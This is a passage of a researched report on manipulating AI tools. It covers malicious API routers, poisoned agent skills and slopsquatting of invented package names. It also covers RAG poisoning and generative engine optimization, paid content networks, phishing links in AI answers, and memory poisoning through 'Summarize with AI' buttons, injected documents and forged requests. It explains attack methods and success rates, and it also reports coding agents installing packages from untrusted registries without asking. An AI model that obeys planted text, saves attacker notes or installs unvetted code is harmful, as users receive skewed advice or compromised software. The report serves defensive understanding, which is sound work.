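The objection is also weaker when the attacker doesn't have to break in. Many developers, often to save money, send their requests through an API router, a service that passes them to different companies' models. The router handles every answer before the developer's software receives it. *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (2026) reports that other researchers have found malicious routers in real use, which can alter a model's commands or steal secrets.

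Developers also download "skills", files of instructions and examples that extend what a coding agent can do. Open marketplaces offer them without requiring a security check. In *Supply-Chain Poisoning Attacks Against LLM Coding Agent Skill Ecosystems*, Qu, Deng and colleagues (2026) hid malicious code in the examples, where an agent might copy it during normal work. Like the kettle seller's fake reviews, this attack doesn't need to give the model any instructions.

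### Invented package names

Programmers install much of their software as packages, ready-made pieces of code from public registries such as PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. Models sometimes recommend a package that doesn't exist. An attacker can ask models thousands of programming questions, collect the invented names, and upload malicious packages under them. If a model later gives one of those names to a developer, the usual install command fetches the attacker's package. *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code* (2026) credits Seth Larson of the Python Software Foundation with coining the term "slopsquatting" for this attack.

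This is at the edge of content manipulation, because the attacker changes what the answer points to, not the answer itself. It also works faster than a planted flaw. *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised* (2026) points out that a Python package can run code during installation, before the developer has tried the program. The attack can therefore succeed even if the fake package then crashes the program and arouses suspicion, as Ryu and colleagues argue it probably would.

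The best-known measurement is *We Have a Package for You!* (2025), in which Spracklen and colleagues generated 576,000 code samples with 16 models. Churilov (2026) summarises the results in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*. On average, 5.2% of the packages that commercial models mentioned didn't exist, compared with 21.7% for open models. The models invented 205,474 different names, but 81% of those names were each produced by only one model, which limits how many people an attacker could reach by registering one of them.

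Churilov gave the same questions to five newer models in April 2026, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2, and generated 199,840 answers. The models invented between 3.6% and 5.0% of the packages they mentioned. DeepSeek V3.2, the only open model, did about as well as the others. All five models had 104 invented names in common, so an attacker who registered one of them could reach users of several companies' models, although the registries block some of the names.

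The newer rates look slightly better than the 2024 commercial average, but this may come from stricter checking. Churilov's first analysis used the older study's lists of real packages and gave 4.6% to 6.1% for the same five models. The revised analysis checked each name against the live registries and excluded correct code in which a package goes by a different name. Judging by these two studies, leading models improved little between 2024 and early 2026, while the best open models caught up.

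Smaller models still suggest nonexistent packages much more often. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) found that about 25% of the Python packages suggested by eight models, some small enough to run on a laptop, didn't exist.

Checking that a package exists isn't enough, because an attacker may already have registered the name. In *Names Can Hurt*, Raj and Sahu (2026) tested coding models that run on a user's own computer. Half of the package names they flagged as suspicious existed on PyPI as low-quality lookalikes of well-known projects. These lookalikes aren't necessarily malicious, but they would have passed a check that only confirms a package exists.

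### Has anyone used the names?

Churilov accidentally created a way to study whether publishing invented package names makes them more likely to be registered, when a list of the names invented by all five models became public. About six months later, 25 of the study's 2,282 invented names (1.1%) had been registered. The published names were no more likely to be registered than the others, though the study was too small to rule out a moderate effect. At least one of the 25 packages contained malware. The other registrations aren't necessarily attacks, because researchers and security companies also register such names to protect people.

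The clearest sign of abuse on a larger scale is PhantomRaven, a campaign that stole developers' passwords and other secrets through npm packages. Underhill (2025), in *Hidden npm Malware Exposes New Supply Chain Weakness*, reports more than 86,000 downloads. Infosecurity Magazine's *Npm Malware Uses Invisible Dependencies to Infect Dozens of Packages* reports that the attackers chose package names to exploit the names that models make up. The campaign began in August 2025 with 126 packages, and three later waves added 88 more by February 2026, according to Fixed Intel's *New PhantomRaven NPM attack wave steals dev data via 88 packages*.

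Download counts don't show how many victims got the package name from a model. Many of the later packages imitated well-known projects, and criminals were using such names to catch typing errors long before chatbots existed. The role of models is also unclear in a campaign of August 2026, in which Sonatype's *'Flooding Dropper' Campaign Hits npm With Nearly 850 Malicious Packages* counted 846 malicious components. OpenSourceMalware's *Russian AI Slopsquatting Publishes 700+ Malicious NPM Packages* attributes the campaign to slopsquatting in its title, but says in the text that the names may have been randomly generated.

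### When an agent installs the package

Coding agents often install packages without asking, so a developer who might have noticed a strange package name doesn't get the chance. *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised* found that agents were fairly good at spotting suspicious names but installed packages from untrusted registries almost every time. An attacker who can edit a project's setup instructions may therefore have more success changing where a package comes from than inventing a convincing name.

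An attacker can also combine tampering with slopsquatting by making a model more likely to invent package names, instead of waiting for it to do so unaided. *Harmless Yet Harmful* (2026) added innocent-looking text to agents' skills, which made the agents invent more packages. With the stealthiest wording, the agents ran an installation in 28% to 43% of cases. *Package Hallucination Attacks on Coding Agents through Prompt Injection in Rule Files* (2026) applies the same idea to the files in which developers set coding rules for an agent.

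A coding agent can also download the wrong repository. A repository's address includes its owner's name, which users often leave out when they ask an agent to download a project, so the agent may guess it. In *Beware of Agentic Botnets*, Spira, Cohen and colleagues (2026) found that models usually guessed the wrong owner for recently popular projects. An attacker can register some of these wrong addresses and put instructions for the agent there. In tests of several coding assistants, with 20 trials for each set-up, the complete attack worked 20% to 65% of the time.

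Researchers tested a related weakness on real companies in August 2026. Some websites publish a file called llms.txt to help AI agents use their documentation. TechRadar's *Top AI tools including Claude, Codex, and Hermes installed suspicious code* reports that the researchers found such files on 120 domains pointing to names that nobody had registered. They registered a package under one of these names, and within an hour a Fortune 500 company's coding agent had contacted their server, according to The News International's *AI coding agents can be tricked in under an hour, researchers find* (2026). The agent had taken the name from the documentation rather than inventing it.

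## Can outsiders skew AI search answers by publishing content?

AI search tools such as Perplexity, ChatGPT's search feature and Google's AI Overviews build their answers from web pages that strangers wrote. So an outsider can try to change an answer just by publishing ordinary visible text, as the kettle seller could with fake reviews.

Experiments on live AI search tools show that outsiders can skew answers by publishing content. This works best on subjects that nobody else has written about, and is much less reliable where good information already exists.

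### From question to answer

*GEO* (Aggarwal, Kalyan and colleagues, 2023) introduced the term "generative engine optimization" and describes an AI search design close to Bing Chat's at the time. One model rewrites the user's question as several simpler searches, and a search engine returns a ranked list of pages. A second model condenses each page, and a third writes the answer from these summaries and adds citations. Simpler tools skip the summaries and give the model the pages themselves.

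Suppose a customer asks an AI search tool which kettle would suit a house with small children. The tool might search for "safest kettle 2026" and "kettle with locking lid", read the first few pages and name three kettles. A seller can try to influence each of these steps.

| Stage | What the software does | What helps a seller's page |
|---|---|---|
| Searching | Turns the question into search phrases | A title that repeats those phrases |
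| Selecting | Keeps a few pages out of a great many | A place on a site that the tool already cites often |
| Condensing | Picks out the points that seem to answer the question | A direct answer, with figures and quotations |
| Writing | Combines the points and adds citations | Other pages that appear to agree |

An AI search tool may read a page without citing it, or cite it without repeating its claims.

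AI search tools also make mistakes even when no one is attacking them. Petrova (2026) reports an analysis in which about one in nine claims in Google's AI Overviews had no support in the cited sources (*Over 10 percent of factual claims in Google’s AI search summaries*).

### Two conditions for a planted text

*PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) presents a formal model of what a planted text has to achieve. (RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, is the technical name for answering from retrieved text.) The attacker chooses a question and a false answer, then adds a few texts to the collection the system searches. The attacker can't read the rest of the collection or query the language model.

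The system converts the question Q and every stored text T into vectors and compares them:

score(Q, T) = similarity of vector(Q) and vector(T)

It passes the k texts with the highest scores to the model. A planted text must therefore meet two conditions:

- **Retrieval condition:** its score puts it among the top k.
- **Generation condition:** the model gives the false answer when the planted text is all it has to read.

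A planted text has to match the question and make the false answer convincing, and these aims can conflict. A copy of the question would match it very closely but contain no answer, while a plain statement of the false answer might not match closely enough. Zou and colleagues therefore wrote each text in two parts, one for each aim.

Researchers planted five texts for each question in a collection of 2,681,468 clean ones. The model gave the planted false answer to 97% of the questions, even though the attacker knew nothing about the retrieval software. Five other attacks each succeeded on less than 70% of the questions. A later version of the attack, described in *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025), needs only one planted text per question.

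A large collection gives little protection because the planted texts compete only with others on the same narrow subject. If the system reads only a handful of texts, five planted ones can displace all the others. But the attacker has to guess the question fairly closely and write new texts for each question.

The researchers also put their texts straight into the collection. They suggest that a real attacker could edit Wikipedia, citing Carlini and colleagues' cautious estimate that someone could maliciously alter 6.5% of its articles. On the open web, a search engine also ranks pages by factors such as a site's reputation, so a planted page that closely matches the question may still not appear in the results.

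### Rewriting a page to win more of the answer

Aggarwal and colleagues studied a milder aim, which was to give an existing page more space in the answer. Their basic measure of a page's visibility was:

visibility = words in sentences that cite the page ÷ words in the whole answer

A second version gave more weight to sentences near the top. The researchers collected 10,000 questions, fetched the top five Google results for each and had GPT-3.5 write answers from them. They then picked one of the five pages at random, had a model rewrite it in one of nine ways and compared the answers.

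Adding statistics, quotations and references to credible sources helped most, with relative gains of around 40%. A page that filled 20% of an answer would therefore fill about 28%. On Perplexity, a commercial tool, the best improvement was 37%.

Marketers often repeat the 40% figure, but the survey *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026) rejects it as a general claim because it was the best result on one measure in one set-up. According to the survey, later studies found that the methods transfer poorly between settings, that competition can wipe out the gains, and that some rewriting made a page harder to retrieve. *Do GEO Gains Survive the Live Web?* (2026) points out that several well-known tests placed the rewritten page directly in the model's input beside a fixed set of competing pages. Such tests can't show whether a search tool would have found the page.

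Communications of the ACM's *When LLMs Learn to Lie* describes a 2024 experiment in which Aounon Kumar and Himabindu Lakkaraju of Harvard changed a model's product recommendations with strings of text that look like gibberish to a person. They found the strings by having software try thousands. A shopper would probably wonder why such a string was on a product page, so a seller would have to hide it.

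*Adversarial Search Engine Optimization for Large Language Models* (Nestaas, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2024) tested text written to make a model prefer one product, including on Bing and Perplexity. The paper also tested how models choose between plug-ins, which are add-ons that fetch information. Claude 3 Opus normally picked a neutral news plug-in that drew on several providers, but a single provider could get Claude to pick its own plug-in instead by rewording the plug-in's description.

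Newer models can still make poor purchases. *AI Shopping Agents Bought A Fake Deal 37% Of The Time* (Manic, 2026) describes 6,156 Christmas shopping runs by nine models. The models bought a plainly fake deal in 37% of the runs, though Claude Opus never did.

### Why sellers manipulate even when they all lose

Nestaas and colleagues also asked Bing and Perplexity to choose among four competing listings, and varied how many used manipulative text. Each seller had a reason to use it, but when many did, they pushed all the listings down.

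An invented example with two kettle sellers shows why this happens. Each kettle sold brings $10 in profit, and manipulating the answers costs a seller $100 a month. If neither seller manipulates the answers, each sells 100 kettles a month. If only one does, that seller sells 150 and the other sells 40. If both do, the recommendations become so unreliable that some customers shop elsewhere, and each seller sells 70. The table shows the first seller's monthly profit.

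| | Second seller is honest | Second seller manipulates |
|---|---|---|
| First seller is honest | 100 × $10 = $1,000 | 40 × $10 = $400 |
| First seller manipulates | 150 × $10 − $100 = $1,400 | 70 × $10 − $100 = $600 |

The first seller earns more by manipulating, whether the second stays honest ($1,400 instead of $1,000) or also manipulates ($600 instead of $400). The second seller faces the same choice. The result is a prisoner's dilemma in which both manipulate and earn $600 each, although they would have earned $1,000 each if both had stayed honest.

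Sellers compete with the same rivals every month, which could help keep them honest. *Dynamics of Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Model-Based Search Engines* (Xiyang Hu, 2025) analyses this kind of repeated competition. Suppose one kettle seller cheats and the other responds by manipulating forever afterwards. The cheater earns $400 more in the first month than it would by staying honest, and $400 less in every later month. Staying honest is therefore more profitable for any seller who values each month's profit at more than half that of the month before. But this threat works only if sellers can tell when a rival is cheating.

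Hu also argues that limiting how often attacks succeed may do little to discourage attackers. In the kettle example, a lone manipulator gains $500 in extra sales. A defence that blocked half of all attempts would cut the expected gain to $250, still well above the $100 cost.

### Made-up subjects on the live web

Several people have gotten an AI tool to repeat something they invented. *AI Chatbots Won’t Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop* (Landymore, 2026) mentions a BBC journalist who got ChatGPT to tell other users that he was a renowned hot dog eating champion. *How easy is it to game AI search results?* (Marketplace, 2026) describes a researcher whose fake deodorant brand ChatGPT recommended over real products.

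Ahrefs, a company that sells software for search engine optimization (SEO), the practice of raising a site's rank in ordinary search results, ran a larger demonstration. In *I Ran an AI Misinformation Experiment*, Makosiewicz (2025) invented a luxury paperweight maker called Xarumei and spread three conflicting stories about it online. According to PPC Land's *What Ahrefs fake brand experiment actually proved about AI search*, he put 56 questions to eight AI platforms. Almost all of them used the stories, even though Xarumei's official FAQ denied them.

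Makosiewicz concluded that AI tools repeat the most detailed story, even if it is false. But Xarumei didn't exist, so its official FAQ was as fictional as everything else written about it. The test suggests that these tools are more likely to repeat detailed claims than a denial. It is much weaker evidence that they would repeat a lie about a real company over well-documented facts.

The most careful test is *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (2026), by Liu, Hong and colleagues, most of them at Fudan University in Shanghai. They first asked ten AI search tools 120 questions to find out which sites each tool cites most. They then used ordinary accounts to publish articles on nine popular sites. The articles covered an invented engineering concept (the "Cactus Gravity Protocol"), an invented keyboard, and the real question of whether AI will replace junior programmers. Each article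 contained made-up names and figures so that the researchers could recognise their material in an answer.

| Subject | Tools that cited the articles within a week | Later answers that cited them | Later answers that repeated a planted detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented concept | 8 of 10 | 62.9% | 32.2% |
| Invented keyboard | 3 of 10 | 36.4% | 4.7% |
| Junior programmers | 3 of 10 | 18.8% | 3.5% |

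The percentages cover only tools that cited the articles, counting from the day each tool first did so. Across all tools and subjects over the whole week, only 17.5% of answers cited an article and 7.5% repeated a planted detail. Perplexity cited the articles on the invented concept fairly often but never repeated their details, so a citation alone doesn't show that an article changed the answer.

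Southern (2026), in *AI Search Tools Cited A Made-Up Concept Within A Week, Paper Finds*, reports that all four tools aimed at the English-language web (ChatGPT, Google's AI search, Grok and Perplexity) cited the made-up concept. They mostly did not cite the other subjects. Only Perplexity cited the articles about programmers, and none of the four cited the keyboard.

The earlier failures seem less reassuring given the results of a second round, in which Liu and colleagues published three posts about each of ten more invented subjects, including a snack shop, a TV show and a theme park. Nine of the ten appeared in the answers of at least three tools each. Overall, 32.4% of answers cited a post and 28.8% repeated a planted detail. The tenth subject, an aroma storage box, seems to have failed because the tools misread its name. DeepSeek didn't cite any of the posts in either round.

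However, hardly anyone would ask about the Cactus Gravity Protocol, and a tool that searches for it can find only the attacker's pages. The researchers also counted any appearance of a planted detail, so a sceptical mention would count too. Their results show that a stranger can influence answers on a topic no one else has written about, but replacing a good answer to a common question is harder.

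The choice of site mattered more than the number of articles. In matched tests on little-known travel destinations, one article on a frequently cited site appeared in the answers immediately. On less-cited sites, it took at least 20 articles, and 40 on a self-hosted blog had no effect within a week. Getting onto the useful sites isn't hard, since 15 of the 22 publishing sites the researchers tried had low or moderate barriers both to opening an account and to posting.

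Liu and colleagues deleted their articles after 11 days, but ByteDance's assistant Doubao was still citing the invented concept four days later, when the test ended.

### A paid network in China

Companies already sell content campaigns meant to influence AI search answers. Liu and colleagues paid a vendor $14 to promote an invented scientific method. The vendor published 13 posts on five sites within 28 minutes, and within another hour Doubao was citing one of them and repeating its invented details. This single purchase can't show how often such services work.

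Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied the trade on a much larger scale in *GEOHunter*. They paid a Chinese GEO vendor for two articles about a fictitious company, then used the accounts that published them to find others that posted in a coordinated way. They found 3,755 accounts on three platforms. The 1,985 they examined closely had published about 466,000 articles that appeared to be paid promotion.

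Few people follow these accounts; the median one on the video site Bilibili had nine followers. The articles reach the public mainly through search engines and AI assistants, and their format has changed to suit them. Ranked lists and answers to buyers' questions made up 16% of the promotional articles from the main Bilibili accounts in 2024 and 57% in 2025.

Tang and colleagues then asked nine assistants, including ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek, for recommendations in categories that the network was promoting. Accounts in the network had written 4.5% of the cited pages. Counting apparent copies on other sites raises the share to 7.2%, and counting every page that named the client raises it to 20%, though the 20% includes genuine coverage. The researchers chose questions that the network was targeting, so these figures don't apply to AI search in general.

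In another 14 categories, the answers named the network's client 52% of the time and the leading brand 68% of the time. Nobody knows how often the assistants would have named these little-known brands without the campaign, so it's unclear how much the campaign helped. Clients that published more articles weren't named more often. The share of answers that named the client ranged from nearly all in some categories to hardly any in others, such as cat food. These results don't support vendors' claims that they can reliably get brands into AI answers.

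AI assistants can respond differently to the same promotional campaign. In one campaign, 188 accounts promoted a bicycle brand in 1,185 articles, and many called it the "king" of a supposed traditional ranking of "one king and four queens". Baidu's assistant Wenxin repeated the ranking in two of three attempts. Google's AI Overviews named an established rival as king and attributed the promoted brand's title to commercial promotion.

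A public record also limited the network's influence. When asked whether a stock-advice company was reliable, the assistants mentioned its regulatory penalty in 19 of 25 answers, despite articles defending the company.

### Scam shops and phishing pages

In August 2026, the security company Netcraft asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity for the login pages of banks and large shops. Antipov (2026) says in *Хакеры взломали ИИ-поиск*, a Russian news report, that 1.7% of the 2,905 answers (about 49) contained a malicious link. In one, Copilot's first link was a fake login page for the US bank Wells Fargo. Another presented a fake site for the department store Kohl's as the official one.

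When Netcraft ran a similar check in 2025, the main problem was links to invented or abandoned addresses. The 2026 answers included working sites that criminals controlled, and Netcraft says scammers are using GEO to promote such sites.

Landymore reports a test by another company, Podqi, which asked chatbots about 151 brands, including where to buy them and whether they had regional websites. Podqi counted a site as risky if it impersonated a real shop, revived a defunct one or sold knockoffs. Perplexity showed a risky site in 15% of its answers, ChatGPT in 8% and Gemini in 4%. Of the answers that showed one, 57% recommended it, 34% listed it without comment and 9% warned the shopper away. Smaller brands were affected most, probably because fewer genuine pages compete with the fakes.

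Both companies sell protection against fake sites, so they benefit when people worry about such sites. They also chose the questions and decided what counted as malicious or risky, though their figures aren't necessarily wrong. The two sets of figures measure different things, since a shop that sells knockoffs may still deliver a product.

A bad link doesn't prove that anyone manipulated the AI tool either. Scammers copied real shops long before chatbots existed, and a tool may pick a copy because it looks like the original. Putting the same questions to an ordinary search engine would show whether AI search makes the problem worse. Antipov describes another study from Fudan University, in which AI search tools screened out 99.78% of ordinary SEO tricks, while methods designed for AI search doubled the chance that manipulated text would reach the answer. The study supports Netcraft's warning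 about GEO but doesn't show that GEO explains the links Netcraft found.

### The dispute over the Pravda network

Researchers disagree about whether similar methods spread political propaganda. The Pravda network is a large group of websites that republish pro-Kremlin material in many languages. In March 2025, NewsGuard, which sells reliability ratings of news sites, reported that ten leading chatbots repeated false claims from the network about a third of the time. NewsGuard attributed this to a deliberate effort to influence AI models by flooding the web, a tactic sometimes called "LLM grooming".

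Later that year, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues challenged this explanation in the *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review*. In their tests, chatbots rarely repeated the network's claims. They argued that chatbots cite Pravda sites because reliable outlets have published little on the subject, not because of manipulation.

The choice of questions may explain much of the difference. NewsGuard built its questions around false claims that the network had already spread, and reliable outlets may never have covered some of those claims. A test with broader questions should find fewer problems.

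Liu and colleagues' results fit the idea that planted content works better when little has been written about a topic. Their articles did far better on an invented concept than on a subject already discussed at length. The researchers avoided political topics, though, so this is only indirect evidence about propaganda.

An information gap can explain why a page gets into an answer, but it doesn't explain why someone published the page. Liu and colleagues published their articles to influence the tools, and the lack of other information helped them succeed. A propagandist can do the same by inventing an event, since no reliable outlet will have written about it. Information gaps and deliberate manipulation are therefore compatible explanations, and a chatbot's answers alone can't show what the network's owners intended.

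The disagreement still matters for the remedy. If gaps in coverage are the main cause, reliable outlets can help by publishing on neglected subjects. But they can't publish in advance about a claim that someone has just made up. In that case, the tool has to identify the source as unreliable or report that it found nothing better.

### Where optimization ends and manipulation begins

Marketers generally present GEO as the successor to SEO. Aggarwal and colleagues proposed it partly to help small businesses, which depend on visitors from search engines and have little control over how AI tools present them. English-language providers that Liu and colleagues surveyed advertise prices from $29 to $2,500 a month. Many of their services are ordinary, such as monitoring what AI tools say about a brand.

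Security researchers look first at how content affects the answer. Zou and colleagues list biased product recommendations, along with financial and medical falsehoods, as possible goals of an attack. This standard is hard to apply without knowing what an unbiased recommendation would be. As Lakkaraju told Communications of the ACM, "It often isn't clear what should appear at the top".

Search companies look at how and why someone produced the pages. Google's spam rules, as revised in March 2024, forbid "scaled content abuse", meaning the production of many pages mainly to manipulate rankings rather than help readers. Google also bans text that visitors can't see. The first rule could cover a campaign like the bicycle brand's, but it might not cover a single misleading article.

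China's advertising law requires advertisements to be recognisable as advertisements, so an unlabelled paid article breaks the law even if every word is true. Enforcement increased after a national television programme in March 2026 showed a GEO service getting major AI assistants to recommend a fictitious product. China's internet regulator then named malicious GEO marketing as a form of AI "data poisoning", although such marketing doesn't have to involve a model's training data.

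In the network that Tang and colleagues studied, about as many accounts published promotional articles each month after the broadcast as before, but the articles changed. The share of the main Bilibili accounts' promotional articles with rankings in their titles fell from 50% in December 2025 to 18% in September 2026, while titles with buyers' questions became more common. A rule against ranking articles would have missed some of the bicycle brand's new ones, which warned readers that rankings were misleading and then explained the brand's "real" standing.

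The most useful test for manipulation is probably whether the content deceives. A kettle seller who publishes accurate safety results in clear language may gain an advantage in AI answers, but customers also get better information. If the seller invents the results, the page is manipulative however well it is written. It is also manipulative to pay for 50 accounts that pose as independent reviewers, even if their praise is accurate, because the AI tool and its users will treat the posts as 50 independent opinions. Hidden text is deceptive too, as are "Summarize with AI" buttons that secretly tell an assistant to favour a company.

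Some methods are harder to judge. One of the nine that Aggarwal and colleagues tested makes a page sound more authoritative without adding information. Advertisers have long done this, and readers may discount a confident tone when it comes from an advertiser. An AI tool may remove that clue by restating the claim in a neutral tone.

Even a clear rule is hard to enforce from the answer alone. The user sees a link to an article, which may be ordinary marketing, a customer's honest opinion or part of a paid campaign. Liu and colleagues note that the answer doesn't show who owns the account or who paid for the article.

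## How can a planted memory skew later advice?

A note planted in an assistant's memory can keep influencing its answers after the page it came from is gone, whereas a paid article can influence AI answers only while search tools keep finding it.

AI companies promote memory as a convenience. The journalism magazine CJR (2026) reports that OpenAI promises "the more you use it, the more useful it becomes", and that researchers have only recently begun to test systematically how memory features affect what people see.

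### How an assistant keeps notes

Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, describe four ways an assistant's notes get saved:

- The model obeys a request to remember something.
- The model follows a standing instruction from the developer to save anything useful.
- The software has the model summarise a long or finished conversation and keeps the summary.
- An agent writes up a completed task as a procedure to reuse.

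Only the first requires an explicit command. In the others, the model selects what to keep from all its input, which may include a web page as well as the user's own words. Dash and colleagues say that current systems have no robust way to track where a note came from, so a stranger's claim can look like something the user said.

Assistants also differ in when they use saved memories. Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) report in *Hidden in Memory* that ChatGPT puts every saved memory into the model's input. Other systems pick the memories whose wording is closest to the question, or use a separate model to choose the relevant ones.

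Many genuine notes describe the user's preferences, so an attacker writes the planted note as a preference too, such as one for a certain brand of drink. When the model reads the note weeks later, following it appears to help the user.

### From a button to a biased answer

Some websites have a "Summarize with AI" button beside their articles. In February 2026, Microsoft's security researchers used an invented website called ProductivityHub to show how such a button can plant a note in an AI assistant's memory. The Decoder's *Some "Summarize with AI" buttons are secretly injecting ads* describes the screenshots from this demonstration.

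The button links to an AI assistant, and the link's web address contains a prewritten request. When the user clicks the button, the assistant opens with the request filled in and starts to answer. The request is to summarise the article and then to remember ProductivityHub as the best source of productivity advice. The assistant gives the user the summary, but it also saves a note, under "Interests", that it summarised the article and treated the site as the user's preferred source.

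Microsoft's demonstration doesn't show a biased answer. Microsoft instead describes a hypothetical finance chief who clicked a similar button on a blog weeks earlier and has forgotten about it. The planted note calls Relecloud, an invented company, the best cloud provider for large businesses. When asked to compare providers, the assistant strongly recommends Relecloud, and the finance chief's company signs a contract worth millions.

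Unlike an instruction hidden in a web page, the button's request reaches the model as a message from the user, so a safeguard that treats user messages as more trustworthy than web pages may treat this request that way too. The user could read the request in the input box, or hover over the button to see the full address, but few people would do either when they are clicking the button to save reading time.

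### What Microsoft counted

Over 60 days, Microsoft's researchers reviewed AI-related links in email traffic and found 50 distinct prompts that tried to plant promotional notes. They came from 31 companies in more than a dozen industries, including finance, health, law and recipes. (OECD's *Microsoft Warns of Widespread AI Recommendation Poisoning Attacks* (2026), which has an AI-generated summary, wrongly gives the number of companies as over 50.)

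All 31 were real businesses, not hackers or scammers, and one sold security products. In many of their prompts, they asked the assistant to remember the company as a trusted or authoritative source. The most aggressive prompts added whole passages of sales copy to its memory.

Microsoft traced the trend to ready-made tools. A free package called CiteMET supplies code for the buttons, and AI Share URL Creator generates the links. Their promoters call them an "SEO growth hack for LLMs", so a marketer who installs one may not think of it as an attack.

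The study shows that companies are trying to plant notes, but it didn't measure how often an assistant saved one, how much later answers changed, or whether anyone was harmed. It also doesn't report how many people clicked. Microsoft found that results varied between assistants and over time, and in several cases it could no longer reproduce previously reported behaviour.

The attempts to plant notes are real, but the finance chief's contract is invented, even though Microsoft follows that story with "This isn't a thought experiment." Microsoft also invented the story of a small business that fails after a poisoned assistant recommends putting all the company's reserves into cryptocurrency. To give that advice, the assistant would have to abandon its usual caution about risky investments, and a note calling one website a trusted source may not be enough to make it do so. The medical danger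 is hypothetical too, because although health sites did use these prompts, Microsoft doesn't report a patient who received bad advice as a result.

### How often does a planted note work?

Laboratory experiments have measured some of what Microsoft didn't. In an early one, *Those Aren't Your Memories, They're Somebody Else's* (2023), researchers tested a chatbot that saved personal statements. They added falsehoods to harmless remarks, for example by following a sentence about liking vanilla ice cream with a claim about UFOs. The chatbot saved the falsehood from 76% of 150 such messages.

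Pulipaka and colleagues assumed a more realistic attacker, who can't write in the conversation but controls a document that the user shares with the assistant. They hid requests to save false notes in news articles, legal filings, code and other documents. They tested separately whether the model saved the note, whether the note came up in a new conversation, and whether it changed the model's behaviour. The table gives the results for notes about a user's preferences and beliefs.

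| Model | Saved the planted note | Note retrieved for a related question | Note affected the conversation once retrieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 94% | 42% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% | 92% | 54% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2% | 91% | 69% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6% | 90% | 83% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 95.0% | 91% | 78% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 96.2% | 95% | 85% |

Across all three stages, the attack succeeded in 41% to 74% of conversations on related subjects, depending on the model. On unrelated subjects, it succeeded in at most 1%. A planted preference for one seller's kettles could therefore skew the advice a user gets when shopping for a kettle, but would hardly ever affect advice about planning a holiday.

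These rates come from an attack in which one model kept rewriting the request, and another criticised the failed attempts, until the wording worked across many documents. A simpler attack, which put the request in a fake user review, got GPT-5.5 to save the note only 4.2% of the time and never worked on Claude Sonnet 4.6, but it worked 62% to 79% of the time on Gemini, Kimi and DeepSeek. The companies in Microsoft's study also used simple wording, but their requests arrived as the user's own message, so neither set of rates applies directly to the buttons.

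The researchers also tried the refined attack on the live websites of ChatGPT and Claude, and it planted the note in 24 of 25 attempts on each. They used only attacks that had already succeeded in the laboratory, so the result confirms that real products are vulnerable but doesn't measure how often such attacks succeed in general.

How much a planted memory affects later advice depends on the design of the memory system as well as the model. Dash and colleagues ran two agents, OpenClaw and Hermes, on the same model. Hermes saved the planted material in 67% of cases and OpenClaw in 34%. Of the saved notes, 65% influenced a later session on Hermes and 17% on OpenClaw. Multiplying these rates gives an overall success rate for the attack of roughly 43% on Hermes and 6% on OpenClaw. Hermes saved notes more freely and loaded them at the start of every session, which helps an assistant remember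 but also makes it easier to poison. OpenClaw looked up its notes only when the agent chose to search.

*MemPoison* (2026) found that poisoned memory skewed the answers of all ten undefended agents it tested, shifting answers to the attacker's target in 55% to 67% of cases. Poisoned notes that came through tools or other agents did more damage than those from the user's input.

A memory that already holds many ordinary conversations offers some protection against planted text. Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), in *MemoryDojo*, planted one piece of text in agents with five different memory systems. The systems saved at least part of it in 61% to 99% of runs, but the agents acted on it in only 8% to 21% of later tasks. When the researchers first filled the memory with about 50 ordinary conversations, the planted text affected no more than about 5% of later tasks, mainly because it competed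 with many other notes.

A low success rate per task can still add up. With one of the five systems, the attack succeeded on 5% of tasks but at least once in 45% of runs. The planted text could also spread if an agent acted on it and saved a record of what it had done. That record became a second poisoned note, which would remain even if the original were deleted.

Planted text can skew later advice without containing an instruction. In *MEMORY Wins All*, Seo, Choi and colleagues (2026) wrote social media comments that read like ordinary opinions. They also built an add-on that summarised social media feeds for an agent, recognised their comments by a hidden statistical pattern in the wording, and had the agent save them to memory. In two of the four kinds of task tested, answers to the user's later questions on the subject took the attackers' side at least 96% of the time on six smaller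 models and 91% of the time on GPT-5.5.

Those rates apply only to people who have installed the add-on, which is a much bigger step than reading a comment. But security checks may not warn them. The add-on, which contained no opinion, passed all eight scanners the researchers tried, and the comments contained no instruction.

### A forged request that bypasses the model

An attacker may be able to write to an assistant's memory without manipulating the model. Browsers automatically attach a user's login cookies to requests, even when a page on another site triggers the request. In cross-site request forgery (CSRF), a malicious page uses this to make the visitor's browser send a request the visitor never intended.

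Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian constructed a scenario in which a request containing an attacker's text goes to the part of an assistant's server that saves notes. If the server doesn't check where the request came from, it stores the text as a genuine memory. The request doesn't pass through the model, so the model has no chance to reject the note before it is saved. In their example, the note gives the attacker's cryptocurrency wallet as an institution's verified payment address. When the user later asks where to send a payment, the assistant supplies that address.

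Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian didn't test this scenario, but the browser security company LayerX reported a similar flaw in ChatGPT in October 2025. It said a forged request could add malicious instructions to ChatGPT's memory of a user, and that people using OpenAI's Atlas browser were especially at risk because it keeps them logged in by default. LayerX told OpenAI about the flaw but withheld the technical details to prevent others from copying the attack, so its account is harder to check.

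The web part of this problem has established remedies, such as checking a request's origin or requiring a secret token that another site can't guess. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian also recommend that assistants ask users to confirm important notes and keep a record of where each one came from.

### Finding and removing a planted note

Microsoft 365 Copilot users can view their saved memories in the settings, delete some or all of them, or turn memory off. Microsoft says most assistants let people view their stored memories. The company also filters known injection patterns in Copilot and tries to separate the user's instructions from outside content.

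Some models refuse suspicious requests to save a note. In Pulipaka and colleagues' tests, Claude was more likely to refuse openly, while the other models more often ignored the failed attempts without comment. An open refusal alerts the user that a document tried to change the assistant's memory.

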